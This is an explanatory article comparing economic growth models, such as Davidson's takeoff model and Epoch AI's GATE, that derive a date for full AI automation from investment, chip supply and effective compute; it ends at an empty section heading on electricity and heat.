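# Economic growth models that derive the date of full AI automation from investment

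## The growth theory behind the models

Growth models are sets of equations that economists use to work out how an economy's output changes over time. Most contain no AI, but in the past decade some economists and AI researchers have added it, usually as a new way of getting work done. Some of their models also make AI progress depend on how much the economy spends on AI. These models calculate the date of full automation, the point at which AI can perform every economically useful task, instead of assuming it. The researcher Tom Davidson built a model of this kind in 2023, and the research group Epoch AI followed with *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) in 2025.

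The models rely on what Epoch AI, in its documentation for GATE, calls an automation feedback loop. Investors fund chips and data centres, as well as research into better chips and algorithms. Both kinds of spending add to the available computing power, which developers use to build more capable AI systems and run more copies of them. These systems take over work that people did before. More work gets done, so the economy produces more, and investors put some of the extra output back into chips and research. Fairly old economic theory explains what determines the speed of this loop.

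### Output, capital and labour

A production function is a formula that gives an economy's output from its inputs. The best-known version has two inputs, capital (machines, buildings, vehicles) and labour:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is a year's output, K the capital stock and L the number of workers. A is productivity, or how much the economy produces from given inputs. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital. Epoch sets it at 0.35, a conventional figure, so 1% more capital raises output by about 0.35% and 1% more labour raises it by about 0.65%. If competing firms pay for each unit of an input what the last unit adds to output, the exponents are also shares of income, with 35% going to the owners of capital (the capital share) and 65% to workers (the labour share).

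Doubling both capital and labor doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 27%, because each machine then has half as many people to work it. The next doubling of capital costs twice as much and again adds 27%.

In Epoch's starting figures for the world economy, output is $110 trillion a year, the capital stock is $450 trillion, and 6.5% of that stock wears out annually. The world saves around 27% of its output, or $29.7 trillion, but replacing worn-out capital takes $29.3 trillion, which leaves almost nothing for expansion. (The two figures are so close partly because Epoch estimated the capital stock from the saving rate.) If the capital stock doubled, output would rise to $140 trillion, but replacement costs would also double and exceed saving, so the stock would shrink back. Saving alone therefore cannot keep such an economy growing. It needs higher productivity or more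 workers, and in GATE the human labour force grows by 0.25% a year regardless of investment.

If a computer can do anything a worker does, investment can expand the labour supply. The table applies the formula to Epoch's figures, holding productivity constant and assuming that each "digital worker" is exactly as useful as a person.

| Case | Capital ($ trillion) | Workers, human and digital (billion) | Output ($ trillion a year) | Saving at 27% | Replacing worn-out capital | Left over |
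|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 450 | 3.6 | 110 | 29.7 | 29.3 | 0.4 |
| Capital doubles | 900 | 3.6 | 140 | 37.9 | 58.5 | −20.6 |
| Capital and workers double | 900 | 7.2 | 220 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 0.9 |
| Workers increase tenfold | 450 | 36 | 491 | 132.7 | 29.3 | 103.4 |

When both inputs double, the larger economy can maintain its capital as well as the smaller one could, so the limit on growth in the second row no longer applies. If digital workers are cheap enough to multiply the workforce by ten, the existing capital becomes far more productive, and more than $100 trillion a year is left over. That money has to pay for the chips the digital workers run on, which Epoch assumes wear out at 30% a year, but whatever remains can buy more of everything.

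Economists call the limiting case an AK economy. Output is then a fixed multiple of a stock that saving can enlarge, so a constant saving rate sustains constant growth. GATE approaches this case as automation proceeds. In their review of the field, *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek describe the same idea as AI letting capital "self-replicate". In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Potlogea and Ho, two of GATE's developers, take this to be the main lesson of the literature on explosive growth, which means growth of gross world product above 30% a year. They write that AI labour is much easier to accumulate than human labour.

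The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE, objected to this description. A digital worker is a running copy of an AI model, which its user switches on and off as needed, so nobody stockpiles digital workers. The stock that grows consists of algorithms, software and specialised hardware. Epoch concedes in the paper that "labour accumulation" is a metaphor. The arithmetic in the table still holds, since money can buy hardware and software, but Golub's objection suggests looking for limits in how fast firms can build chips and how fast algorithms improve.

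### Saving as a choice

The table held saving at 27%. The Ramsey model, which Frank Ramsey proposed in 1928 and David Cass and Tjalling Koopmans developed in the 1960s, instead solves for saving. A social planner, an imagined decision-maker who allocates the whole economy's resources, divides each year's output between consumption and investment to make people's lifetime welfare as high as possible.

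Two numbers describe what people want. One is impatience: Epoch discounts future welfare by 5% a year. The other, written η, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At Epoch's setting of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth only about 37% as much to somebody whose consumption has doubled. Together they give a simple rule for the best plan:

growth of consumption = (return on investment − discount rate) / η

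If investment returns 5% a year, the planner has no reason to postpone consumption, so consumption stays flat. At a return of 20%, consumption should grow by about 10% a year, and the planner may initially consume less and invest the difference to make that growth possible.

The planner in GATE's default version knows that full automation is coming, so investment in chips can surge long before the chips earn much. The planner also has more investment options than in the textbook model: ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research. The problem is too large to solve with a formula, so Epoch searches for the best path numerically.

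### Ideas that get harder to find

The discussion so far has held productivity constant. But income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, far longer than capital accumulation alone could explain. Most growth economists attribute the rest to ideas. Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, stressed that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use a spreadsheet program that was written once.

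In early models built on this insight, a given number of researchers produces a given rate of progress, so doubling their number should permanently double the rate. Charles Jones argued in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this, and he altered Romer's model to fit. The result became known as semi-endogenous growth theory. In it, each further percentage gain in productivity takes more research than the one before. Growth still comes from research inside the model (the "endogenous" part), but research has to keep expanding to hold the growth rate steady, and in the long run the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population.

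Computer chips are the standard example of research getting harder. From 1971 the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year for decades, a pattern known as Moore's Law. Jones (2021) reports in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that by the end of the period, doubling the density of a chip took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. The data suggest that growth is even harder to sustain in the US economy as a whole. Jones roughly estimates that research effort has to grow by about 3% a year to keep productivity growing by 1% a year.

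Jones attributes only about a fifth of US growth since 1950 to population growth. The rest came from more education, better use of talent and a rising share of people doing research, none of which can keep increasing forever. Jones therefore thinks growth could slow markedly. He also considers a way to avoid this slowdown that interests AI forecasters. If machines can replace people in producing ideas, the number of "researchers" no longer depends on births.

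Epoch applies Jones's theory only to the efficiency of chips and algorithms. It measures research in dollars instead of people, so AI research can expand as fast as the planner is willing to fund it. General productivity, the A in the production function, stays fixed, so an AI that discovers a better battery adds to output in GATE only through the labour it replaces. Epoch acknowledges that this may make its growth figures too low. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, include the effect of AI discoveries on general productivity, which creates a feedback loop where automation produces ideas and those ideas produce more automation.

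### Tasks and weak links

To describe the path to an AI that can do everything, economists divide work into tasks that machines take over one at a time, an approach that Joseph Zeira set out in 1998. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) starts from a simple version in which a worker can produce one unit of a task that has not been automated, and a unit of capital can produce one unit of a task that has. The exponent α in the production function then reflects the importance of the automated tasks, and long-run growth of output per worker equals productivity growth divided by (1 − α). If productivity grows at 1% a year, output per worker grows at about 1.5% a year when α is 0.35 and at 5% when α is 0.8.

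Growth and the capital share were both roughly stable through most of the twentieth century. This is a problem for the theory, because two centuries of automation should have raised both.

Aghion and his co-authors fit the record better by changing the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. In Zeira's simple version, this elasticity is exactly 1. Above 1, plenty of one task compensates well for a shortage of another, while below 1 it compensates badly and the scarce tasks limit total output. A hospital that can read unlimited scans at no cost still treats only as many patients as its nurses can look after. Jones and Tonetti call such scarce tasks weak links, because they keep total output finite even when the supply of other tasks is infinite.

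William Baumol described the economy-wide version in 1967. Sectors whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, become cheap and shrink as a share of the economy, while slow-improving services take up a growing share. Aghion and colleagues write that growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They show that an economy in which firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year can grow at an ordinary, steady rate, rather than explosively, even as the automated share approaches 100%. Epoch's GATE model also assumes an elasticity below 1, so the tasks still left to people hold back output until AI can do them all.

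### Computing power as an input

In these models, computation lets AI take over a task. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. AI systems use computation in two ways.

In training, a computer processes enormous amounts of data and adjusts the system's internal numbers, its weights, until the system performs well. Developers pay for training once and can then copy the weights as often as they like, which makes a trained model nonrival in Romer's sense. Inference is running the finished system, and every use takes more computation. In GATE, training mainly determines which tasks AI can do, and inference determines how many digital workers are doing them. Within limits, extra inference can also replace some training. A chess program plays better if it has longer to search, and a language model can often solve a harder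 problem by reasoning for longer.

Better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations. To put hardware and software on one scale, Epoch multiplies the number of operations by a factor for algorithmic efficiency and calls the product effective compute. Epoch starts by assuming that software efficiency improves by 70% a year. At that rate, a data centre that bought no more chips would double its effective compute in about 16 months. Unlike better hardware, which has to be bought, better software raises the effective compute of every chip already installed. Golub thought this difference was central to the economics and knew of no earlier model that included it.

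The case for relying so heavily on effective compute comes from scaling laws, the finding that AI performance improves fairly predictably as training computation grows. Epoch acknowledges in *GATE* that this single number leaves out relevant information. It does not distinguish between a technique that only halves the cost of work AI already does and one that saves little but makes a whole class of new tasks possible. It also omits the supply of training data, which could run short while chips remain plentiful.

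### Integrated assessment

Epoch calls GATE an integrated assessment model, a term from climate economics. William Nordhaus, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics with Romer, pioneered such models in the 1970s to combine economics and climate science, which specialists had mostly studied separately. In his models the economy produces goods and emits carbon dioxide, the emissions cause warming, and the warming damages the economy. A Ramsey planner weighs the cost of cutting emissions now against the damage later.

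GATE has the same structure as Nordhaus's climate models, with computer science in place of climate science. Spending produces effective compute, effective compute automates tasks, and automation changes the output available for spending. Epoch says that assessing AI's economic impact takes both computer science and economics, so the label "integrated assessment model", borrowed from climate economics, fits. But warming in Nordhaus's models reduces output and so restrains the activity that caused it, while automation in GATE raises output and so funds more automation.

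## Models that assume an AGI date and models that produce one

In many economic models of AI, the authors choose how fast automation will proceed and calculate how it would affect output, wages and jobs. Any date for full automation (which many authors call AGI, for artificial general intelligence) in these conditional models is an assumption. Climate scientists often take a similar approach when they choose a path for future emissions, without modeling the economics behind it, and calculate how much warming would follow.

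Other models calculate the date, though some still take the future growth of computing power as given. In Davidson's takeoff model and GATE, computing power depends on investment, which depends on output, so these models include the whole feedback loop.

### Wages on the way to an assumed date

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity. They prefer to measure complexity by how much computation a machine needs for the task, which is, for example, almost none for adding numbers and a lot for walking over uneven ground. Teaching economics contains many such tasks, from recalling a theory to reading students' expressions. They keep the list of tasks fixed because they regard a new job, such as prompt engineering, as a new combination of old tasks. At any moment, machines can do every task below a certain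 complexity. This threshold rises exponentially, at a rate they choose with Moore's Law in mind.

How long people keep some of the work depends on how complex the hardest human tasks are. In the "business-as-usual" scenario complexity has no upper limit. Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish. The AGI scenarios have a most complex task, on the argument that the human brain's computing capacity is finite. One could try to estimate that maximum and work out the date from it, but Korinek and Suh go in the opposite direction. They pick the date and set the maximum to match:

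complexity of the hardest task = today's threshold × e^(g × T)

Here g is the growth rate of the threshold and T is the number of years until full automation. T is 20 in the baseline AGI scenario and 5 in the aggressive one, because Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

The paper's main results concern wages. Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises wages, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers them. Labour keeps earning more than capital as long as

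K/L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, L is the number of workers and K is capital, in units that each do one worker's job on an automated task. If K and L are equal, workers lose their advantage when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, they keep it until 91%. Beyond that point a worker earns only what a machine would earn for the same job. The fall can be abrupt. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour and tasks that substitute very poorly for each other, wages climb until machines can do just over 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85% before the share reaches 91%.

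Saving counteracts this because each additional machine makes the remaining human work scarcer. Korinek and Suh call the result a race between automation and capital accumulation, and they calculate the outcome for the case without a most complex task. With their parameter values, faster automation raises wage growth as long as machines take over less than 9% of the remaining tasks a year. Between 9% and 18%, capital cannot keep up and wage growth slows. Above 18%, wages eventually collapse and stay flat.

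In the business-as-usual scenario, output grows by about 2% a year and wages roughly keep pace. In the baseline AGI scenario, wages rise slightly, then collapse before year 20. In the aggressive scenario, they collapse after about three years. According to the paper's wage equation, wages fall to a little over a third of their starting level and stay there while the economy grows by 18% a year. In a fourth scenario, AI rapidly automates a large share of tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages also collapse in this scenario, but they start to recover around year 9, when enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again. After full automation, wages cannot recover, however much people save.

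The 18% long-run growth rate follows from the Ramsey rule for consumption growth. A unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year. Subtracting 0.1 for wear and 0.04 for impatience, then dividing by η, which is 2 here, gives 0.18. The rate would be the same whether AGI arrived in five years or fifty, so it is only as reliable as the assumption about how productive capital is once machines can do everything.

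The wage results also depend on the model's other assumptions. If 10% of income goes to minerals or some other fixed resource, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour loses its scarcity after 25. Automating research instead raises the earnings of both workers and capital, and can set off runaway growth. Korinek and Suh also consider "nostalgic jobs", such as priests and judges, which a society might reserve for people even after machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages can keep rising despite AGI.

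### Scenarios that stop in 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, does not include an AGI date. It models the US economy only to 2030, largely because it leaves out advances in robotics. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62% of workers.

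A scenario in this model consists mainly of five assumptions about AI: the share of the economy's tasks it can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, how much each use saves, how often it replaces the worker instead of helping, and how many new tasks appear for people to do. All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14% of tasks and people used it for a tenth of that work. They diverge mostly after 2027.

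| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP growth, per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
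| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks and people use it for 40% of that work, so it is involved in 12% of workers' tasks. Each use cuts the cost by a little over a third. Since labour receives 60% of income, this raises productivity across the economy by about 3%. Most of the remaining gain in GDP comes from investment. AI makes capital more profitable, and the capital stock ends up 14% larger than it would have been.

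Average wages rise in this model even in the extreme scenario, whereas they collapse in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. This is because AI in this model cannot automate non-cognitive occupations. Displaced cognitive workers struggle to move into those occupations, so labour there becomes scarce and non-cognitive wages end up 34% higher than without AI, while cognitive wages end up 11.5% lower. Total labour income barely changes, and nearly all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

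Some of these results are sensitive to the model's assumptions. If the supply of capital responds only a third as strongly to higher returns, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9% below its path without AI instead of 10% above it. Unemployment depends heavily on how fast wages adjust. With fully flexible wages, only 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed in the extreme scenario, but their wages are 42% lower than without AI.

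A larger economy spends more on research in this model, but the new ideas never make AI more capable. In the extreme scenario, the extra spending adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030. Korinek and colleagues write that any gains from AI improving itself are "hard-coded" into their assumptions. The model also does not separate chips from other capital, so it cannot show whether investors would pay for the AI that the extreme scenario requires.

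Its strength is that people who disagree about AI can put their beliefs into the same model. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how much people will use it. They then ran the model on the answers of the 3,259 who completed every relevant question. In the median result, GDP in 2030 was 8.6% higher than it would be without AI, close to the "substantial" scenario. Anthropic's online tool *What will our economic future look like?* lets visitors run the model on their own predictions. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to their scenarios, but they argue that most of the assumptions are measurable, so data from the next few years should show which scenario is closest.

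A government could use a conditional model to plan unemployment insurance for a particular path of automation, but not to find out whether a tax on chips would delay AGI, because nothing in the model economy affects AI's progress.

### Dates from a projection of computing power

To calculate a date, a model must link AI's abilities to a quantity that grows. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors framework, from 2020, is an early and influential example. Cotra estimated how much computation training a transformative AI would take, partly by comparison with the human brain. She then projected how much computation developers could afford in each future year, given trends in chip prices, algorithms and spending. In the framework, transformative AI arrives when developers can afford the required computation.

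The AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in December 2025, also takes the growth of computing power as given, along with the number of human researchers. It extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete to estimate when AI could take over coding and later the rest of AI research. Unlike Cotra's framework, it includes a feedback loop in which AI does more of the research, algorithms improve faster, and later milestones arrive sooner. But revenue from better AI does not fund extra chips in the model. Its milestones concern AI research and other cognitive work, so none is quite the same as full automation.

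A user can calculate with a model of this kind how much later AGI would come if the supply of computing power grew half as fast, but has to judge separately whether disappointing profits would cause such a slowdown. This limitation probably matters little over a year or two, since firms order chips and start building data centres well in advance. It matters much more over ten or twenty years, because by then AI companies may need a noticeable share of the world's output to keep computing power growing at the same rate.

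### Davidson's model and GATE

Davidson's takeoff model and GATE calculate that share. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) was mainly interested in how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate 100%. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary, the model combines features of Cotra's framework with growth models of automation such as that of Aghion and colleagues. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe a second feedback loop, in addition to the one through investment, in which automation speeds up hardware research, making computation cheaper and leading to still better AI.

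Epoch AI had already written the code for Davidson's model and run the simulations when it built GATE, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. GATE has three modules. The AI development module turns spending on chips and research into effective compute. The automation module uses effective compute to calculate the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of digital workers doing them. The macroeconomic module combines digital workers, people and ordinary capital to produce output, and a social planner decides how much of that output goes back to the AI development module.

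| Part of the model | Davidson's takeoff model | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI | A reinvestment rule, under which spending grows faster once AI has automated enough work | A social planner chooses spending for all years, knowing what it will lead to |
| Research on chips and algorithms | People do it, with AI taking over more of the tasks | Depends on the money spent, whoever does the work |
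| Automation | More effective compute in training lets AI do harder cognitive tasks | More effective compute in training lets AI do harder tasks of every kind |
| Output | Combines many tasks, and scarce ones hold it back | The same, with ordinary capital and an optional fixed resource |
| How AI speeds up its own progress | More output to invest, and automated research | More output to invest |
| What the user has to supply | Training compute for full automation, and the FLOP gap | Training compute for full automation, and the FLOP gap |

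Davidson's model and GATE would respond differently if AI became excellent at designing chips and algorithms but remained poor at everything else. In Davidson's model, this would speed up AI progress directly. In GATE, it would help only by increasing output and therefore the money available, because a dollar of research buys the same progress whether a person or an AI does the work. Epoch chose this approach for simplicity, and suggests that users who expect human researchers to remain a bottleneck should lower the returns to research spending.

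GATE's planner also makes more decisions than Davidson's rule covers. Besides dividing each year's output, it splits effective compute between training new AI systems and running existing ones, and assigns human workers to tasks. These choices depend on each other and on their later effects. For example, training a larger model leaves less computing power for today's digital workers but makes difficult tasks easier to automate later.

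Epoch describes GATE's link between computing power and automation as similar to Korinek and Suh's. In both models, AI takes over harder tasks as computing power grows. The main difference is that Korinek and Suh choose the growth rate, while in GATE it results from the planner's spending. Because Epoch built the modules to work independently, other economists could connect GATE's AI development module to a different model of wages or output.

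### The requirement that both models assume

In both Davidson's model and GATE, the user has to supply the amount of computation required to train an AI that can do everything. In GATE, full automation arrives when the effective compute of the largest training run, with an allowance for extra computation while the AI is working, passes that requirement. Investment determines how quickly AI developers reach the requirement, but investment, research and economic growth don't change it.

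GATE also assumes that full automation is possible. Epoch offers an option that makes the planner unsure whether more computing power will ever automate the last tasks, which may make the planner invest more cautiously. But in the simulation, enough computing power always automates those tasks, so the planner's uncertainty can delay full automation but not make it impossible.

These models add the speed of the approach to full automation, and Davidson's figures show how much that can matter. In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson's best guess for the FLOP gap between 20% and 100% automation is four orders of magnitude, and the simulations cross it in a median of three years. That pace requires the effective compute of the largest training run to grow about 22-fold a year. Korinek and Suh cite an estimate that the computation behind leading AI systems had been doubling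 roughly every six months. If that continued and software improved by 70% a year, Epoch's starting assumption, effective compute would grow about sevenfold a year and crossing the gap would take nearly five years.

Because investment can respond, these models, unlike the others, can be used to calculate, for example, how much a tax on AI research, a shortage of chip factories or a lower saving rate would delay full automation. Their dates still depend on the training requirement, which nobody can observe in advance. A thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by about three and a half years at sevenfold growth a year, and by a little over two years at 22-fold growth.

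## Building chips and factories

GATE measures the world's physical computing power as the number of operations that its AI chips can perform in a year. This stock, Q, grows as investors buy chips and shrinks as chips wear out:

change in Q per year = H × I − δ × Q

I is yearly spending on chips, excluding any extra cost of expanding quickly. H is the number of operations a year that a dollar of new hardware provides. Epoch AI starts it at 10^18, based on the price and speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Better designs raise H for new chips but don't improve chips already bought. Depreciation, δ, is 30% a year, so half of the chips bought today are gone in 2.3 years.

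The 30% comes from the Titan supercomputer, whose 18,688 graphics chips lasted 2.8 years on average before they failed. Replacements fitted in 2017 often lasted more than three years. The *GATE* paper adds that owners also retire chips when better ones come out. But an outdated chip still performs operations, so 30% may be too high when chips are so scarce that owners keep old ones running.

### The price of growing quickly

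Making more chips takes new factories, specialised machines and pure chemicals, and few companies supply them. GATE represents these difficulties with an adjustment cost, an extra cost of expanding the stock quickly:

total spending = Q / (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1]

Here x = H × I / Q is the new capacity as a share of the existing stock, and Q / H is what the existing stock would cost at ordinary prices. The timescale a (2 years by default) sets how soon the extra costs begin, and the exponent χ (4 by default) sets how steeply they rise. Subtracting 1 makes the total cost zero when there are no orders, and dividing by χ × a makes the first chip cost the ordinary price.

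It is easier to see what the formula does after dividing total spending by the ordinary, frictionless price of the same chips:

price multiple = [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] / (χ × a × x)

If investors add a fraction g to the stock in a year, the multiple is ((1 + 2g)^4 − 1) / (4 × 2g). Adding 50% gives a multiple of 3.75, and adding 100% gives 10. The last chip costs much more than the average one because ordering it raises the price of expansion for everybody.

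| Added to the stock in a year | Average price multiple | Multiple for the last chip | Average, mildest settings | Average, harshest settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 8 | 1.6 | 24 |
| 100% | 10 | 27 | 2.3 | 156 |
| 200% | 39 | 125 | 4.3 | 1,476 |

The last two columns use the ends of Epoch's ranges, 3 to 5 for the exponent and 1 to 4 years for the timescale. Doubling the stock in a year could cost 2.3 or 156 times the ordinary price. The extra cost also applies to replacements. With the default settings, just keeping the stock constant means replacing 30% of it each year at 2.3 times the ordinary price.

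There is little direct evidence for the exponent. Economists usually give ordinary capital an exponent of 2, and Epoch chose a higher one because chip supply is harder to expand. Its documentation describes 50% a year (one divided by the timescale) as roughly the growth rate at which adjustment costs become significant. This understates the costs, because with an exponent of 4 the price has nearly quadrupled at that rate. In the documentation's worked example, which uses an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year, doubling the stock wastes around 70% of the money, but the formula gives 33%. With the default settings, it gives 90%.

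### Paying more or waiting longer

The evidence for the timescale is better, and comes from how long it takes to build a chip factory, or fab. In *No Permits, No Fabs*, VerWey (2021) examined about 635 fabs built worldwide between 1990 and 2020. On average, they took 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. Regional averages ran from 584 days in Japan to 781 in Southeast Asia, which Epoch gives as 1.6 to 2.2 years.

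These figures leave out permits and planning, so the full wait is longer. Semiconductor Digest reports an industry estimate that going from permitting and design to production takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe. It also says that a very large fab in Taiwan took about 20 months to build. But VerWey counted only new sites, and firms such as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, often extend existing fabs.

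These figures measure waiting time, which GATE converts into a price. In its formula, an investor with enough money can have any amount of computing power within a year. With a true two-year lag, capacity ordered today would all arrive in two years, however much the investor paid.

Davidson's takeoff model takes another approach and limits how fast chip production can grow. It assumes that at some point companies and governments will "wake up" to how much money advanced AI could make. After that, they are willing to pay for far more chips than factories can supply. Davidson (2023), in the *Takeoff speeds report*, estimated that chip production would then grow by about 22% a year, and would be surprised by less than 10% or more than 40%. (These are continuously compounded rates, so 22% means an increase of about 25% over a full year.)

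Davidson based the 22% on TSMC's revenue growth, the growth of weapons production in the Second World War and the time it takes to build a fab. He called the report's investment figures "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data" and ignored the rise in chip prices that the rush would cause. The largest training run can grow faster than the number of chips, because developers can devote a larger share of the world's chips to it. He guessed that this share could rise tenfold every two years, up to a realistic maximum of about 10%.

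Suppose today's stock of chips would cost $100 billion at ordinary prices and investors want four times as many chips. For simplicity, no chips wear out or improve, and the stock grows at a steady rate in the GATE column. The table shows the cost of reaching the target by each date.

| Target reached after | GATE's formula | Two-year lag | Davidson's 22% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $30 trillion | Impossible | Impossible |
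| 2 years | $3 trillion | $300 billion | Impossible |
| 4 years | $920 billion | $300 billion | Impossible |
| 6.3 years | $600 billion | $300 billion | $300 billion |

With $920 billion to spend, investors reach the target after four years under GATE's formula and after two years with a lag. With $30 trillion, they reach it after one year under the formula but still need two years with a lag. A lag therefore matters most when investors are extremely eager, as these models predict they will be shortly before full automation.

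A lag also slows the feedback loop. If every chip earned enough in a year to pay for another one, and new chips arrived immediately, the stock of chips would grow 2.7-fold a year and reach ten times its size in 2.3 years. If new chips took two years to arrive, growth would settle at about 1.5-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take 5.4 years.

How much a two-year lag in building factories would delay full automation depends on how well investors can see ahead. GATE's default planner has perfect foresight, so it could order factories two years before it needed them. The lag would mainly restrict the first two years of the simulation, when new capacity would depend on orders placed before the simulation began. Investors who react only to current revenue would always order late.

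### How fast computing power has grown

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

These estimates cover additions to the stock. According to Epoch AI, the stock itself roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 estimate 2.6-fold growth in a year.

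For the stock to grow 2.5-fold a year while 30% of it wears out, investors have to add chips at a rate of about 120% of the stock a year. At that rate, GATE's formula gives a chip price 14 times the ordinary one. The actual price seems to be much lower. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the AI chips sold so far at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. Since the stock tripled in 2025, around 10 million were probably added that year. They would cost $250 billion at $25,000 each, the H100 price in Epoch's sales data, and $3.5 trillion at 14 times that price. Actual spending on AI chips was in the hundreds of billions.

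Some of the cost of scarcity may already be in the $25,000. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four leading US chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) spent only $52 billion on components in 2025. Customers paid more than that for the chips, and the difference covers design, software and large profits, which might shrink if chips were plentiful. But spending on components rose 2.4-fold from 2024 to 2025 while newly installed computing power rose 2.7-fold, so components cost slightly less per unit of computing power. That is hard to reconcile with a steep adjustment cost, even allowing for better chips.

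GATE's simulation nevertheless starts at about the right speed. It begins in 2025 with $200 billion of yearly spending on chips and enough chips to perform about 10^28 operations a year. With those numbers, the formula has computing capacity initially growing at a rate equivalent to 2.7-fold a year.

This seems to be because a low starting stock offsets the high adjustment cost. The starting stock of 10^28 operations a year equals about 330,000 H100s, whereas Epoch's later sales data imply at least 5 million at the start of 2025. Epoch got the low figure by dividing estimates of 10^29 or more by ten, because developers could not use all of that capacity for AI. But it did not apply the same discount to new chips, which makes each purchase look ten times larger relative to the stock. If GATE started with 5 million H100s, the same $200 billion would increase the stock by only about 12% in the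 first year.

The data also exceed Davidson's limit. Expressed as a continuous rate, 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power is about 92% a year. Subtracting roughly 25% for better chips leaves about 67% for growth in the number of chips, which is three times Davidson's central estimate of 22% and well above the 40% that would have surprised him. But the central estimate describes a world in which AI already uses much of the chip industry's output. Until then, AI companies can also get more chips by taking capacity from makers of other products, and Davidson expected growth to slow once AI chips made up most of the industry's output.

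### Packaging, memory and lithography

AI companies could take over some existing chip production from other buyers, but not all of it. An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data. Advanced packaging joins the parts with very short, dense connections. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, the four leading designers used over 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and memory, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. They could get more logic dies by outbidding phone and PC makers, but few other companies were buying the packaging and memory.

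Packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025. TSMC relieved it by expanding its packaging capacity from about 13,000–16,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, with no sign of a two-year wait. Packaging plants, at least, can apparently expand faster than VerWey's figures for new fabs suggest.

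Memory became the main bottleneck in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. All three major suppliers are practically sold out. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix, including the ASML lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

GATE's formula describes part of this well, since customers are offering extra money to speed up expansion. But it also assumes that anyone can buy more chips at some price. When suppliers are sold out, extra money mostly changes who gets the existing supply, and total supply grows only once new production lines open. For memory, a lag between spending and supply seems more accurate. Even existing factories have a short lag, because they make logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships.

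Advanced logic production is likely to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, as AI takes a larger share of it. VerWey's construction times will then matter more than they did in 2025. GATE's formula doesn't capture this change, because its price multiple depends only on how fast the stock of AI chips grows. Doubling the stock costs ten times the ordinary price whether AI uses a tenth of the world's advanced factories or all of them. The formula probably overstates the cost of recent growth, but it may be about right, or even understate the cost, once AI can no longer take capacity from other industries.

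### Electricity and heat

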